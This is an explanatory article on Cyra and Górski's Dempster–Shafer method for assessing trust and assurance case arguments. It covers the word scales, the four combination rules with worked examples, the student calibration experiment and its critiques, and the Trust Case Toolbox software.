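# Cyra and Górski's Dempster–Shafer method for assessing assurance arguments

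## Trust cases and the problem of judging them, up to 2007

Visual Assessment of Arguments (VAA) is a method for assessing how well a written argument and its evidence support the argument's main claim. Lukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski developed it at Gdańsk University of Technology in Poland and published it between 2008 and 2011. An expert judges the small parts of an argument in ordinary words, and a program converts the words into numbers and combines them into a verdict on the whole argument. The method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence that lets a person leave part of their belief uncommitted. *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) gives the fullest account.

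Cyra and Górski designed the method for assurance cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system has some required property. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition of assurance as justified grounds for confidence that a claim holds or will hold. The best-known kind of assurance case is the safety case, in which a manufacturer argues that a product is adequately safe for a given use in a given environment. In their call for papers, the organisers of the DSN 2007 *Workshop on Assurance Cases for Security* noted that laws, regulations and standards increasingly required safety cases.

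### From safety cases to trust cases

The Gdańsk group came to the subject through DRIVE, a European research project with eight partners. The project built a computer system to track medicines from the manufacturer to the patient's bedside, using coded labels on the drugs and coded wristbands on the patients, and ran a pilot version in Milan. Arguing that the system was safe was not enough, because the hospital also had to keep patients' records private, and the two aims can conflict. Strict access control protects privacy, but in an emergency a doctor needs the record at once. In *An Approach to Trust Case Development*, Górski, Jarzębowicz and colleagues (2003) therefore treated safety and privacy as parts of trust and argued for both in what they called a trust case, which included a separate claim that the safety and privacy claims do not contradict each other.

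The group soon extended the term "trust case" to cover any property. Cyra and Górski (2008) used a trust case in *Extending GQM by Argument Structures* to decide what to measure when evaluating a framework for complying with standards. Górski, Cyra and colleagues (2008) remark in *Representing and appraising Toulmin model arguments in trust cases* that a trust case could equally well support the claim that Greece is lovely in summer.

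The DRIVE trust case contained 97 claims, 92 arguments, 234 facts and 121 assumptions. Górski and colleagues explained in 2003 that there were so many assumptions because in many places they could not find enough facts. Roughly a third of the premises on which the argument ultimately rested were therefore assumptions. Readers could see all of this on the diagram, but had no way to combine it into a judgement of how far to trust the system. The 2003 paper ends with plans to colour arguments according to their strength and to study what that strength depends on.

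### The Trust-IT argument model

The group built Trust-IT, a framework for writing, maintaining and assessing trust cases. They adapted its argument model from one that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Toulmin distinguished the claim, the data offered for it, the warrant that links the data to the claim, a qualifier for how much confidence the claim deserves, and the rebuttal, which is whatever counts against the claim.

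Cyra and Górski illustrate their version with part of the trust case for PIPS, a European system that delivered personalised health and lifestyle services. The top claim, C0, is that the information supplied to PIPS is valid. The argument strategy, which is the basic idea for supporting the claim, is to go through the channels by which information about a patient reaches the system. The warrant, W0, justifies this strategy by identifying the channels and explaining that if they supply valid information, the information available to the system is valid too. The argument has four premises. C1 concerns the information from medical devices connected to PIPS, C2 and C3 cover questionnaires and the reading of product codes, and A1 is that patients do not intentionally enter false data.

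C1, C2 and C3 are claims in their own right, so each needs a further argument, and the structure grows downwards into a tree. A1 is an assumption, which the writers accept without further justification. Trust-IT also has facts. A fact is either obvious or rests on evidence in some outside document, and a node of the type "reference" points to that document. One such fact, F1, appears below C1, which has two separate arguments in its favour:

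- Under warrant W1a, the information from the devices is reliable if the devices themselves are reliable (C4) and the channels of data transmission are reliable (C5).
- Under warrant W1b, the information is reliable if the devices conform to the European Medical Devices Directive (F1) and such conformity implies that their information is valid (C6).

A critic can attach a counter-argument strategy to any claim to give reasons why it is false. For example, a log of corrupted readings from the devices would belong in a counter-argument against C1. The group seldom used counter-arguments, so the trees that reviewers had to judge consisted mostly of reasons in favour of the claims.

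Warrants in Trust-IT need not be logically conclusive. Someone may accept every premise under W0 and still object that the list of channels is incomplete, and the writers can respond by adding an argument to support the warrant. An assessor therefore has to judge the steps of the reasoning as well as the premises. However, the model has no node for Toulmin's qualifier. Górski and colleagues left the qualifier's role to the appraisal method, so that method is needed to complete the Toulmin model.

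### Why a large case is hard to judge

Suppose a hospital manager asks how well the PIPS argument supports C0. If the devices are unreliable, the argument under W1a fails. The other argument may still support C1, though a reviewer would want to know why devices that conform to the directive are failing. Even without C1, the questionnaires and product codes give C0 some support. One false premise thus weakens some claims more than others, even in this fragment of a handful of nodes. *Supporting Assurance by Evidence-based Argument Services* (Górski, Jarzębowicz and colleagues, 2012) mentions arguments of up to several thousand elements.

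Failure statistics are of limited help. Engineers can measure how fast hardware wears out, but software faults are design mistakes, and the 2003 paper on DRIVE describes their statistical properties as very hard to quantify. Arguments about software rely instead on logic, accepted practice and engineering judgement. Górski and colleagues cite research in experimental psychology showing that people have difficulty making complex inferences from uncertain sources. In *An approach to evaluation of arguments in trust cases*, Cyra and Górski concede that a non-expert may be unable to fully understand a trust case, and propose that an expert assess it on the user's behalf and pass on the result. The expert still needs a way to combine hundreds of local judgements into one.

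Reviewers already had checklists, and catalogues of the fallacies common in safety arguments. These can expose a bad inference, but Cyra and Górski observe that they do not address the strength of the evidence. Herd and colleagues point out that Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing assurance arguments, still leaves experts to judge how to treat uncertain and conflicting evidence and how to combine several supports for one claim.

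### Belief, plausibility and uncertainty

The probability an assessor gives for a premise such as A1 may not show how much the assessor knows about it. Because the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1, an assessor who knows nothing about patients' honesty is likely to answer 0.5. An assessor who has studied the question at length and found the evidence evenly balanced is likely to give the same answer.

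Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes between these two people. Arthur Dempster began it in the 1960s as a framework for upper and lower bounds on probability, and Glenn Shafer extended it in a 1976 book. In Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, an observer first lists the possible states of affairs, exactly one of which is true. The observer then divides one unit of "belief mass" among single states, groups of states, or both. Mass on a group expresses the belief that one of its states is true, without any belief about which one.

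For a single statement s there are only two states, s and not-s, and so three places to put the mass: on s, on not-s, or on the pair. Writing m for the mass in each place, the quantities that Cyra and Górski need are:

- belief: Bel(s) = m(s)
- plausibility: Pl(s) = m(s) + m(s or not-s)
- disbelief: 1 − Pl(s) = m(not-s)
- uncertainty: Pl(s) − Bel(s) = m(s or not-s)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always sum to 1. Belief is the share of support that the evidence gives directly to s. Plausibility is the most belief that s could reach if further evidence favoured it. Ordinary probability is the special case in which the pair {s, not s} has no mass, so belief and plausibility are equal.

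Herd and colleagues use a formula from subjective logic, the calculus that Jøsang built on these ideas. With p items of evidence for a statement and n against it, they compute belief as p/(p + n + 2), disbelief as n/(p + n + 2) and uncertainty as 2/(p + n + 2). The constant 2 is customary for a yes-or-no question, and a larger constant would make uncertainty fall more slowly as evidence comes in. Three possible states of knowledge about A1 can serve as an example. In the first, nobody has checked what patients enter. In the second, auditors have checked eight groups of patients and found honest entries in four and deliberate falsehoods in four. In the third, they have found honest entries in all eight.

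| Evidence on A1 | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 for, 4 against | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 for, 0 against | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

An assessor who had to reduce each row to one probability, by splitting the uncertainty equally between A1 and its negation, would get 0.5 for both of the first two rows. But with no evidence, the hospital should commission some audits, whereas with evenly split evidence, it has good reason to think that patients sometimes lie and should consider cross-checking what they enter. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) calls the difference between these two cases fundamental, and notes that on this formula, reaching 0.5 against 0.5 with no uncertainty left would take an infinite amount of evidence on both sides.

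The 0.6 in the middle row is a ceiling only if the existing disbelief stays the same. Under the counting formula, a long run of honest audits would also reduce the disbelief and raise plausibility above 0.6. VAA does not count items of evidence, so the formula serves here only to make the numbers concrete.

Because the three shares sum to 1, any such opinion is a point in an equilateral triangle, which Jøsang introduced as the opinion triangle. *Belief Calculus* puts complete uncertainty at the top corner, full belief at the bottom right and full disbelief at the bottom left. The height of a point above the base is its uncertainty. With no evidence, A1 is at the top corner. With evenly split evidence, it is directly below that corner, one fifth of the way up from the base. With eight favourable audits, it is at the same height but on the right-hand edge. The points on the base are ordinary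 probabilities, which Jøsang calls "dogmatic" opinions because they leave no room for ignorance. Cyra and Górski later laid their two scales of words over this triangle.

### The first attempt, in 2005

The group had used Dempster–Shafer theory before VAA. Górski and Zagórski (2005), in *Reasoning about trust in IT infrastructures*, proposed a way to quantify trust in a computer system. A Polish-language chapter, *Using Dempster-Shafer approach to support reasoning about trust in IT infrastructures* (2005), and a conference paper, *An approach for evaluating trust in it infrastructures* (2006), also applied belief functions to the problem. When Cyra and Górski surveyed the field for their 2011 article, they knew of only two Dempster–Shafer methods for assessing arguments, their own and the one from 2005, and they bluntly criticised the older one.

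The method asked assessors for numbers without defining what the numbers meant. One expert's 0.7 for F1 might mean "most of the directive's requirements are met" and another's "I am fairly sure that all of them are", and a program that combines the two cannot detect the difference. The method also covered only two situations, inferring a conclusion from facts and inferring one from sub-claims. This division is based on the type of node and ignores the type of reasoning. W0 and W1a both rest on sub-claims, for example, but a failed premise affects them quite differently. Cyra and Górski report that the method was hard to adapt to the different kinds of inference in real arguments.

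The most damaging fault of the 2005 method was that its result depended on how the argument was drawn. The PIPS case, for example, could present conformity with the directive either as a fact with a reference to the certificate or as a claim supported by a single fact. The two versions are the same in substance, so they should give C0 the same support. Cyra and Górski write that different representations of the same argument led to different assessments, but they give no worked example and no figures for the size of the differences. Górski co-authored the 2005 method, however, which makes his criticism of it easier to credit than a rival's would be.

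### The alternative of Bayesian networks

Other researchers had used Bayesian belief networks, including Wu and Kelly (2007) and Littlewood and Wright (2007). A Bayesian network is a diagram of statements, each with a table giving its probability for every combination of truth and falsehood among the statements it depends on. C0 has four premises, so its full table needs 16 entries, and someone has to supply a number for cases such as "the devices are unreliable and patients lie, but the questionnaires and product codes are sound". Every other claim in the tree needs a table as well.

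Cyra and Górski object that these networks demand much expertise from their users and a lot of input before they yield any conclusion. They "believe" that methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory are much more promising because they are much easier to apply, but they report no trial in which assessors tried both approaches on the same argument. Ease of use is also a separate matter from accuracy. They are right about the input, since an assessor of C0 under VAA judges the warrant and the premises and never sees a table of 16 combinations. But the entries in that table record how the premises work together, and a method without them has to combine the premises by a general rule.

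## The word scales and the four combination rules, 2008 to 2011

VAA has four such general rules. They all use belief and plausibility, so the program first has to convert the assessor's words into those two numbers.

### From words to numbers

The assessor rates a statement on two scales. The Decision scale has four verdicts: acceptable, tolerable, opposable and rejectable. The Confidence scale has six levels. The highest is "for sure", followed by "with very high confidence" and then "with high confidence". Below these come "with low confidence", then "with very low confidence", and at the bottom "lack of confidence". Together the two scales give 24 possible ratings, such as "with very low confidence tolerable".

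Four of the 24 assessments pair a verdict with "lack of confidence". Górski and colleagues reason that these four mean the same thing, because someone with no evidence has no grounds for preferring "acceptable" to "rejectable". They merge the four into one point, which leaves 21 distinct assessments and turns the rectangular grid into a triangle. This is Jøsang's opinion triangle with verbal labels. "Lack of confidence" is the corner of complete uncertainty, and "for sure acceptable" and "for sure rejectable" are the corners of full belief and full disbelief.

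In the simplest version, the numbers behind the words are evenly spaced. The verdicts from rejectable to acceptable are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the confidence levels are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With Dec and Conf for the two numbers, Cyra and Górski convert an assessment of statement s as follows:

- Bel(s) = Conf(s) · Dec(s)
- Pl(s) = 1 − Conf(s) · (1 − Dec(s))

Conf is therefore the total mass assigned for or against s, and Dec is the fraction of that mass in favour of s. For example, "with high confidence opposable" has Conf 0.6 and Dec 1/3, which gives belief 0.2, disbelief 0.4 and uncertainty 0.4.

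The program converts a computed result back to words by calculating Conf = Bel + 1 − Pl and Dec = Bel / Conf, then picking the nearest word on each scale. When Conf is 0, the division is undefined and Dec is 1 by convention, which is harmless because Dec has no meaning in that case.

### Rating a single element

People rate only the elements that have no argument beneath them: facts, assumptions and basic warrants. For each one, the assessor follows four steps.

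1. If there is no evidence for or against the statement, answer "lack of confidence" and stop.
2. Otherwise, compare the evidence for the statement with the evidence against it, and choose a verdict.
3. Estimate how much more evidence it would take to be sure of that verdict, and choose a confidence level.
4. Combine the two answers.

Cyra and Górski apply the steps to F1, the fact that the PIPS devices conform to the Medical Devices Directive. In one scenario, good evidence shows that the devices fulfil the requirements, but nobody has formally certified them yet, so F1 is "with very high confidence acceptable". In another, the devices meet most of the requirements but fail a significant one, and the evidence is substantial but incomplete. This makes F1 "with high confidence opposable".

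This removes the ambiguity of the numbers in the 2005 method, because failed requirements now lower the verdict and gaps in the evidence lower the confidence. In the second scenario, the devices pass most of the requirements but the verdict still leans against F1, so the assessor has to decide how much the one failure matters rather than count passes.

The same steps work for a warrant. Suppose a formal review's inventory of the channels into PIPS lists some less important channels that the argument leaves out. Cyra and Górski rate W0 "for sure tolerable" because the assessor has nothing more to find out and the reasoning has a known gap.

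After the ratings, the program works up the tree to the top claim. It computes the assessment of each claim once its warrant and premises have assessments.

### Four kinds of argument

Which rule applies depends mainly on what happens to the conclusion when one premise fails. Cyra and Górski had already given each type of argument its own rule in 2008, in *An approach to evaluation of arguments in trust cases*. The types are:

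- NSC-argument (necessary and sufficient conditions). If every premise holds, so does the conclusion, and if one premise is false, the conclusion is false. W1a is an example: the information cannot be reliable if either the devices or the transmission channels are unreliable.
- SC-argument (sufficient conditions). If every premise holds, so does the conclusion, but if one is false, nothing follows. Under W1b, a device that fails to conform to the directive may still give correct readings.
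- C-argument (complementary). Each premise covers a part of the conclusion, so losing one weakens the support without destroying it. W0, with its separate channels, is of this type.
- A-argument (alternative). Two or more independent arguments each support the whole conclusion, as the two arguments for C1 do.

Górski and colleagues report that the great majority of warrants in real trust cases fit one of the four types, though they give no counts. By 2011 Cyra and Górski had added that many of the others can be broken down into combinations of these types.

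C-arguments and A-arguments are the hardest to tell apart. Cyra and Górski illustrate the difference with the claim that a person is healthy. Examinations by an eye doctor, a throat specialist and a dentist cover different parts of the person's health, so they form a C-argument. General fitness and a comprehensive medical examination each relate to the person's health as a whole, so they form an A-argument. A general examination and laboratory tests partly overlap, and it is often unclear where. The pragmatic answer is to use the C-rule if the overlap seems insignificant and the A-rule if it seems significant.

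### Premises under one warrant

In the formulas below, c is the conclusion, w the warrant and a1 to an the premises. The NSC-rule multiplies:

- Bel(c) = Bel(w) · Bel(a1) · … · Bel(an)
- Pl(c) = 1 − Bel(w) · [1 − Pl(a1) · … · Pl(an)]

One poorly supported premise is enough to lower belief in the conclusion. Multiplying the premises' plausibilities gives the share that no premise rules out. The rest, reduced by the warrant, becomes disbelief in the conclusion.

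The SC-rule has the same formula for belief but fixes Pl(c) at 1, so an argument of this kind can never count against its conclusion. If F1 is "for sure rejectable" and everything else in the argument is "for sure acceptable", the NSC-rule would make the conclusion "for sure rejectable". The SC-rule gives "lack of confidence", which is the right result for W1b.

For C-arguments, the rule is a weighted mean. Each premise has a weight k for its share of the support:

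- Bel(c) = Bel(w) · [k1·Bel(a1) + … + kn·Bel(an)] / (k1 + … + kn)
- Pl(c) = 1 − Bel(w) · {1 − [k1·Pl(a1) + … + kn·Pl(an)] / (k1 + … + kn)}

The formula divides by the sum of the weights, so it always treats the premises as together covering the whole conclusion. Anything they leave out, like the minor channels missing from W0, can lower the result only through the warrant.

The formulas use the belief in the warrant but not its plausibility. An assessor who knows nothing about W0 and one who is certain that W0 is wrong both give it a belief of 0, so the conclusion gets "lack of confidence" in both cases. This is reasonable because a bad inference is no evidence that its conclusion is false. The formulas have the same form as Shafer's "discounting", which Sentz and Ferson (2002) describe in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* as multiplying a source's belief by the source's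 reliability.

Still, the first assessor needs information about the channels, while the second wants a different argument. The method distinguishes ignorance from rejection for premises but not for warrants. It also treats "with high confidence tolerable" and "with low confidence acceptable" as equivalent ratings of a warrant, since both give a belief of 0.4.

Claims, facts and assumptions all enter these formulas in the same way. Cyra and Górski intended this to fix the 2005 method's dependence on how the writers drew the argument, and it partly does. With a fully believed warrant, the C-rule and the NSC-rule pass a single fact's belief and plausibility up unchanged, so conformity with the directive counts the same whether it appears as a fact or as a claim resting on that fact. The SC-rule passes up the belief but discards any disbelief. If the warrants are less than certain, each extra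 layer lowers the belief. For example, three steps in a row, each with a warrant rated "with very high confidence acceptable", reduce a belief of 1 to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

### Separate arguments for one claim

The A-rule combines the results of whole arguments. Let B, D and U be the belief, disbelief and uncertainty that each of two arguments, 1 and 2, gives to the claim. Then:

- Bel(c) = B1·B2 + B1·U2 + U1·B2
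- 1 − Pl(c) = D1·D2 + D1·U2 + U1·D2

Belief in the claim comes from the cases in which both arguments support it, or one supports it and the other neither supports nor rejects it. Two arguments rated "with high confidence acceptable" each have B = 0.6 and U = 0.4, so belief in the claim is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84.

The method first swaps a counter-argument's belief and disbelief and leaves its uncertainty unchanged. If the log of corrupted device readings makes a counter-argument against C1 "with high confidence acceptable", that counter-argument enters the A-rule as "with high confidence rejectable".

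Suppose C1 has this counter-argument and one equally strong argument in its favour. The products are 0.24 for C1, 0.24 against it, 0.16 for neither side, and 0.36 where the two arguments contradict each other. Dempster's original rule deletes the contradictory 0.36 and divides the rest by the remaining 0.64, which gives belief 0.375, disbelief 0.375 and uncertainty 0.25. VAA uses an alternative that Ron Yager proposed in *On the Dempster-Shafer framework and new combination rules* (1987). Yager's rule moves the contradictory share into uncertainty, so belief and disbelief stay at 0.24 each and uncertainty rises to 0.52.

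Sentz and Ferson recount Lotfi Zadeh's well-known objection to Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and allows 1% for a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also allows 1% for a tumour. Dempster's rule discards the doctors' conflicting beliefs, which make up nearly all of the total, so the tumour becomes certain. Yager's rule assigns 0.0001 to the tumour and leaves the other 0.9999 uncommitted.

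The case against Dempster's rule is just as strong for VAA. In the C1 example, the rule gives Conf 0.75, higher than the 0.6 of either argument alone, so two directly contradictory arguments would increase the assessor's confidence. If one argument were "for sure acceptable" and the other "for sure rejectable", which the scale allows, the rule would require dividing by zero.

Cyra and Górski say that two opposed arguments with the same level of confidence would produce "lack of confidence". If the confidence levels are evenly spaced, that is true only when both arguments are "for sure". In the C1 example, Conf is 0.48, which is nearest to "with low confidence", and Dec is 0.5, midway between tolerable and opposable. In general, when two opposed arguments each have confidence x, Conf is 2x(1 − x). This is 0.48 for "high" or "low" and 0.32 for "very high" or "very low", so the nearest level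 in all four cases is "low confidence". Assigning different numbers to the levels might change which is nearest, but some belief would remain on each side unless "high confidence" counted as certainty.

Yager's rule has a cost, which appears with a third argument. Sentz and Ferson point out that the rule is not associative, meaning that the order of combination can change the result. Cyra and Górski print the formula for two arguments and say only that more than two require "appropriate modifications". Take two arguments for C1 and one against, all with high confidence:

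| Order of combination | Belief | Disbelief | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two favourable arguments first, then the opposed one | 0.336 | 0.096 | with low confidence tolerable |
| One favourable and the opposed one first, then the other favourable one | 0.552 | 0.096 | with high confidence acceptable |

Yager's own remedy keeps the contradictory share separate until all the arguments have been combined, then adds it to uncertainty. This gives the result in the first row regardless of the order of the arguments.

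The A-rule also requires the arguments to be independent. If someone enters the same argument twice, the belief rises from 0.6 to 0.84 with no new evidence. Less obvious double counting could easily occur in the two arguments for C1, because the manufacturer might use the same test results both to show that the devices are reliable and to obtain certification under the directive. Sentz and Ferson note that Dempster–Shafer theory assumes independent sources, and they call how to establish independence an important philosophical question. An assessor of a trust case has to check for independence by reading the evidence behind each branch.

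### The published examples, by hand

Cyra and Górski illustrate each rule with an example and give the verdicts in words, without the intermediate numbers. The figures in the next table come from putting evenly spaced values into the published formulas, not from Cyra and Górski.

| Example | Belief | Disbelief | Conf | Nearest words | Published words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two arguments, both "high confidence acceptable" | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | very high confidence acceptable | very high confidence acceptable |
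| NSC: warrant certain, one premise "low confidence rejectable", the other "low confidence acceptable" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | low confidence rejectable | low confidence rejectable |
| NSC: the same, with both premises "low confidence rejectable" | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | high confidence rejectable | high confidence rejectable |
| C: the argument for C0 | 0.272 | 0.04 | 0.312 | low confidence acceptable | high confidence acceptable |
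| C: the same, with A1 at "lack of confidence" | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 | very low confidence acceptable | low confidence acceptable |
| SC: the argument from the directive | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | very low confidence acceptable | low confidence acceptable |

In the argument for C0, W0 is "with high confidence tolerable", so Bel(w) = 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. One of the three claims has weight 6 and is "with very high confidence acceptable", and the other two have weight 4 and are "with high confidence acceptable". A1 has weight 6 and is "for sure tolerable". The weighted mean of the beliefs is (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 2/3) / 20 = 0.68, and that of the plausibilities is 0.9. Multiplying by Bel(w) gives belief 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.272 and disbelief 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04. For the SC example, the belief is the product of 0.6, 1 and 0.4.

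The A and NSC examples match the published results. The C and SC examples give the right verdict but one confidence level too low, probably because the published results use scaling functions instead of even spacing. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, could not reproduce the group's results by hand because they lacked those functions, but they succeeded with the group's software. Their copy of the C0 example lists A1 as "for sure acceptable" instead of "for sure tolerable". That difference cannot explain the lower confidence level, because under the C-rule Conf(c) is the warrant's belief times the weighted mean of the premises' confidence levels, and "for sure" is 1 in both cases.

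A difference of one level can change the verdict further up the tree. Suppose C1 rested on two arguments, with the results of the first NSC example and the SC example. With 0.24 for the second argument, the A-rule gives belief 0.144 and disbelief 0.304, or "with low confidence opposable". With 0.4, the even-spacing value for the published words, it gives 0.24 for both belief and disbelief, so the verdict is no longer against C1.

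### What the author of the argument has to choose

The assessor rates the elements, but the argument's developer chooses the type of each step and sets the weights for C-arguments. Cyra and Górski give no procedure for setting the weights, and for choosing the types they offer only the definitions and the rule of thumb about overlap. Graydon and Holloway also criticize the lack of a procedure for the weights, and they doubt that anyone could write strict guidelines for such choices.

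The group's examples show that an argument's type is not always obvious. In 2008, Górski and colleagues gave "argument from decomposition" as an example of a C-argument, and illustrated it with an argument that the information from medical devices is valid. In 2011, the group presented the argument that this information is valid because the devices and the channels are reliable as an NSC-argument. If the devices are certainly reliable and the channels certainly are not, the NSC-rule makes the conclusion, C1, "for sure rejectable", while the C-rule with equal weights puts it halfway between tolerable and opposable.

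The choice of weights can also change the verdict. Suppose that patients certainly enter false data, so that A1 is "for sure rejectable", while W0 and the other three premises are "for sure acceptable". With the published weights, A1 has 6 of the 20 units of weight, and C0 has belief 0.7 and disbelief 0.3, or "for sure tolerable". If the developer had given A1 a weight of 2, the belief would be 14/16, or 0.875, and the nearest words would be "for sure acceptable". The developer usually wants the case to succeed, so a reviewer has reason to examine the weights as closely as the evidence.

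## The calibration experiment and the software, 2008 to the present

The developer of an argument chooses its types and weights, but the designers of the method assign the numbers to the words. Cyra and Górski started with evenly spaced numbers. They had no evidence that this spacing was right, and they warned that the choice of numbers could significantly affect the results, so they asked people to judge some small arguments and fitted the numbers to the answers. Cyra and Górski (2008), in *Expert assessment of arguments*, reported experiments to calibrate and validate the method, and their 2011 article describes one in detail.

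### How the scaling functions work

A scaling function replaces the evenly spaced numbers with fitted ones. The ends of both scales stay the same, with "for sure" and "acceptable" at 1 and "lack of confidence" and "rejectable" at 0. The four confidence levels in between change from 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to c1, c2, c3 and c4. "Tolerable" and "opposable" change from 2/3 and 1/3 to d1 and d2.

A computed result can fall between two words, so the function also needs values there, and it joins the fitted points with straight lines. For a confidence x between 0.6 and 0.8, for example:

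- s(x) = 5 · (c1 − c2) · (x − 0.6) + c2

Cyra and Górski required only that a higher rating never get a lower number, and they chose straight lines as the simplest way to ensure this.

The program scales the assessor's ratings, applies the combination rule, converts the result back with the inverse of the scaling function, and picks the nearest words. For example, an NSC-argument might have a certain warrant and two premises rated "with high confidence acceptable". With even spacing, the result is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is nearest to "with low confidence". If c2 were 0.8 and c3 were 0.4 (invented values), the product would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The inverse function would convert this to 0.52, which is nearest to "with high confidence".

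Cyra and Górski gave each rule its own function so that they could calibrate the rules as well as the words. "With high confidence" can therefore stand for one number in an NSC-argument and another in a C-argument. If the multiplication in the NSC-rule makes conclusions weaker than people think they should be, higher constants can partly compensate. But no choice of constants changes the results at the ends of the scales, so one "for sure rejectable" premise under a certain warrant always makes the conclusion of an NSC-argument "for sure rejectable".

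### The experiment with students

The 2011 article describes the aim as matching the rules to "expert assessments". The participants were 31 students in the last year of a master's degree in information technology. They had a good background in logic and mathematics and had attended a two-hour lecture about trust cases.

Cyra and Górski divided the participants into three groups, one each for the A-rule, the C-rule and the NSC-rule. They left out the SC-rule because it is similar to the NSC-rule. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of a false premise, which is where the two rules differ.

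Each student received five simple trust cases. In the C and NSC groups, a case had a claim, an argument strategy, a warrant and some premises, and the students first rated the warrant. The C group also set the weights. In the A group, a case had a claim and several separate arguments for it. The experimenters then supplied randomly chosen ratings for the premises, or for the whole arguments in the A group, and the student marked a rating for the conclusion on the triangle. Each case had ten sets of ratings, so every student made 50 judgements. Each student then repeated 10 of these, selected at random, to test consistency.

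This design isolates the combination step. The students rated the warrants and set the weights themselves, so a rule could use the same inputs as the student whose answer it had to match. But the students did not have to rate a fact from its evidence or decide an argument's type, and no case had more than one step of reasoning. The results therefore do not show how errors build up in a tree with hundreds of nodes.

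Before the analysis, Cyra and Górski excluded one student who had cheated on the consistency questionnaire and others who had not answered every question. They also excluded students whose answers seemed unreasonable, such as those who accepted a conclusion with high confidence when its premises were "with high confidence rejectable". This left 24 of the 31 students, who had made 1,200 judgements and 240 repeats.

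The article does not report how many students Cyra and Górski excluded for each reason. The number excluded for the last reason matters, because discarding answers that look illogical is likely to bring the remaining answers closer to a rule with the same logic. They defend the exclusions by noting that the rest of the group had answered the same questions very differently.

### What the results mean

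Cyra and Górski measured "consistency", the distance between a student's first answer and the same student's repeat, and "accuracy", the distance between a student's answer and the result of the fitted rule. For both, they squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root, so large differences count for more. The unit is one step on the word scale, such as the step from "with high confidence" to "with low confidence" or from tolerable to opposable. A student who moved one step on every repeat would score 1, as would a student who gave the same answer on three of four repeats and moved two steps on the fourth.

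| Rule | Questionnaires used | Consistency: confidence | Consistency: verdict | Accuracy: confidence | Accuracy: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-rule | 8 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| C-rule | 10 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| NSC-rule | 6 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Lower numbers are better in every column. The students differed from themselves by 0.62 to 1.03 steps, and the rules differed from the students by 0.66 to 1.10. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the students. The five cases had no known right answers, so the experiment could not show whether the students or the rules were correct.

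Cyra and Górski conclude that the rules match the students about as well as the students match themselves, and that this is the best result the data allowed. The first claim describes the table fairly, but the second does not follow. Suppose each student has a settled view of an argument, and the first answer and the repeat each depart from it by some random error. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the two answers differ from each other by about 1.41 times as much as each differs from the settled view. A rule that predicted the settled view perfectly would then be closer to the student's answers than the student's repeats are.

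For confidence under the A-rule, this ideal distance would be 1.03 / 1.41, or about 0.73, while the actual distance was 1.06. For the verdict under the C-rule, the ideal would be 0.44 and the actual distance was 0.78. Only the NSC-rule's verdicts come close, with an ideal of 0.62 and an actual distance of 0.66. Students also disagree with one another, and a single set of constants cannot match all of them, so the rules may still be near the best that any common formula could do, but the table alone is not enough to tell.

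Cyra and Górski do not report how far the evenly spaced rules were from the students' answers, so the benefit of the fitting is unknown. They also did not test a simpler formula, such as the plain average of the premises' ratings.

### Objections and missing follow-up

Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging but see two main weaknesses. The first is that Cyra and Górski used the same answers to fit the constants and to test the rules, so the rules might work well only for the arguments in the experiment. Graydon and Holloway suggest cross-validation, which means fitting a formula on part of the data and testing it on the rest. With five cases per rule, Cyra and Górski could have fitted the constants on four cases, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every case.

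The main concern is that the constants may reflect the peculiarities of the people or arguments used, since the smallest group's 300 judgements came from six people and five arguments. The number of constants matters less, because each rule has only six.

The other weakness is that the sample may not represent real assessors or real arguments. Experienced professionals might judge differently from students, and five small arguments of each type might not resemble those in a real assurance case. Graydon and Holloway add that people in general might assess such arguments wrongly. That would be a problem for VAA, because the Gdańsk group justified the method partly by people's difficulty with complex inference. Even on single steps, which the group could argue are much easier to judge than a whole case, the students' confidence ratings shifted by about one level between the first answer and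 the repeat.

In 2011, Cyra and Górski wrote that further calibration needed more data and that more experiments were in preparation. No published follow-up is known, either with students or with practising assessors. In 2016, Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for quantifying confidence. They knew of only two empirical assessments, the calibration experiment and a survey that asked 21 safety experts for their opinion of a different technique. In *Using Evidence-based Arguments to Support Dependability Assurance* (2019), Górski still refers readers to the 2011 article for the details of the method and mentions no newer trial.

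### Trust Case Toolbox and the ANGEL project

The group built the method into its software while the method was still in development. By 2008, the group's first tool, Trust Case Toolbox (TCT), was a web application that let several people share and edit a trust case. It also supported argument assessment.

The method is called "visual" because of how an assessor enters a rating. TCT displays the opinion triangle with a small hollow marker, which the assessor drags to a position. The matching words appear beside the triangle, and three bars show the current levels of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Dragging the marker towards the top corner visibly increases the uncertainty. Assessors can also choose the words directly, and they do not need to know any of the formulas.

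The group used the method in two EU-funded projects, PIPS and ANGEL. ANGEL developed a platform for wireless sensor networks and a system that used it to monitor patients at home. The trust cases covered patients' safety, their privacy and the security of critical information. Górski and colleagues describe part of the safety argument in their 2012 paper. One hazard was that an alarm, for example about smoke or a patient's worsening health, might not reach the right person correctly and in time.

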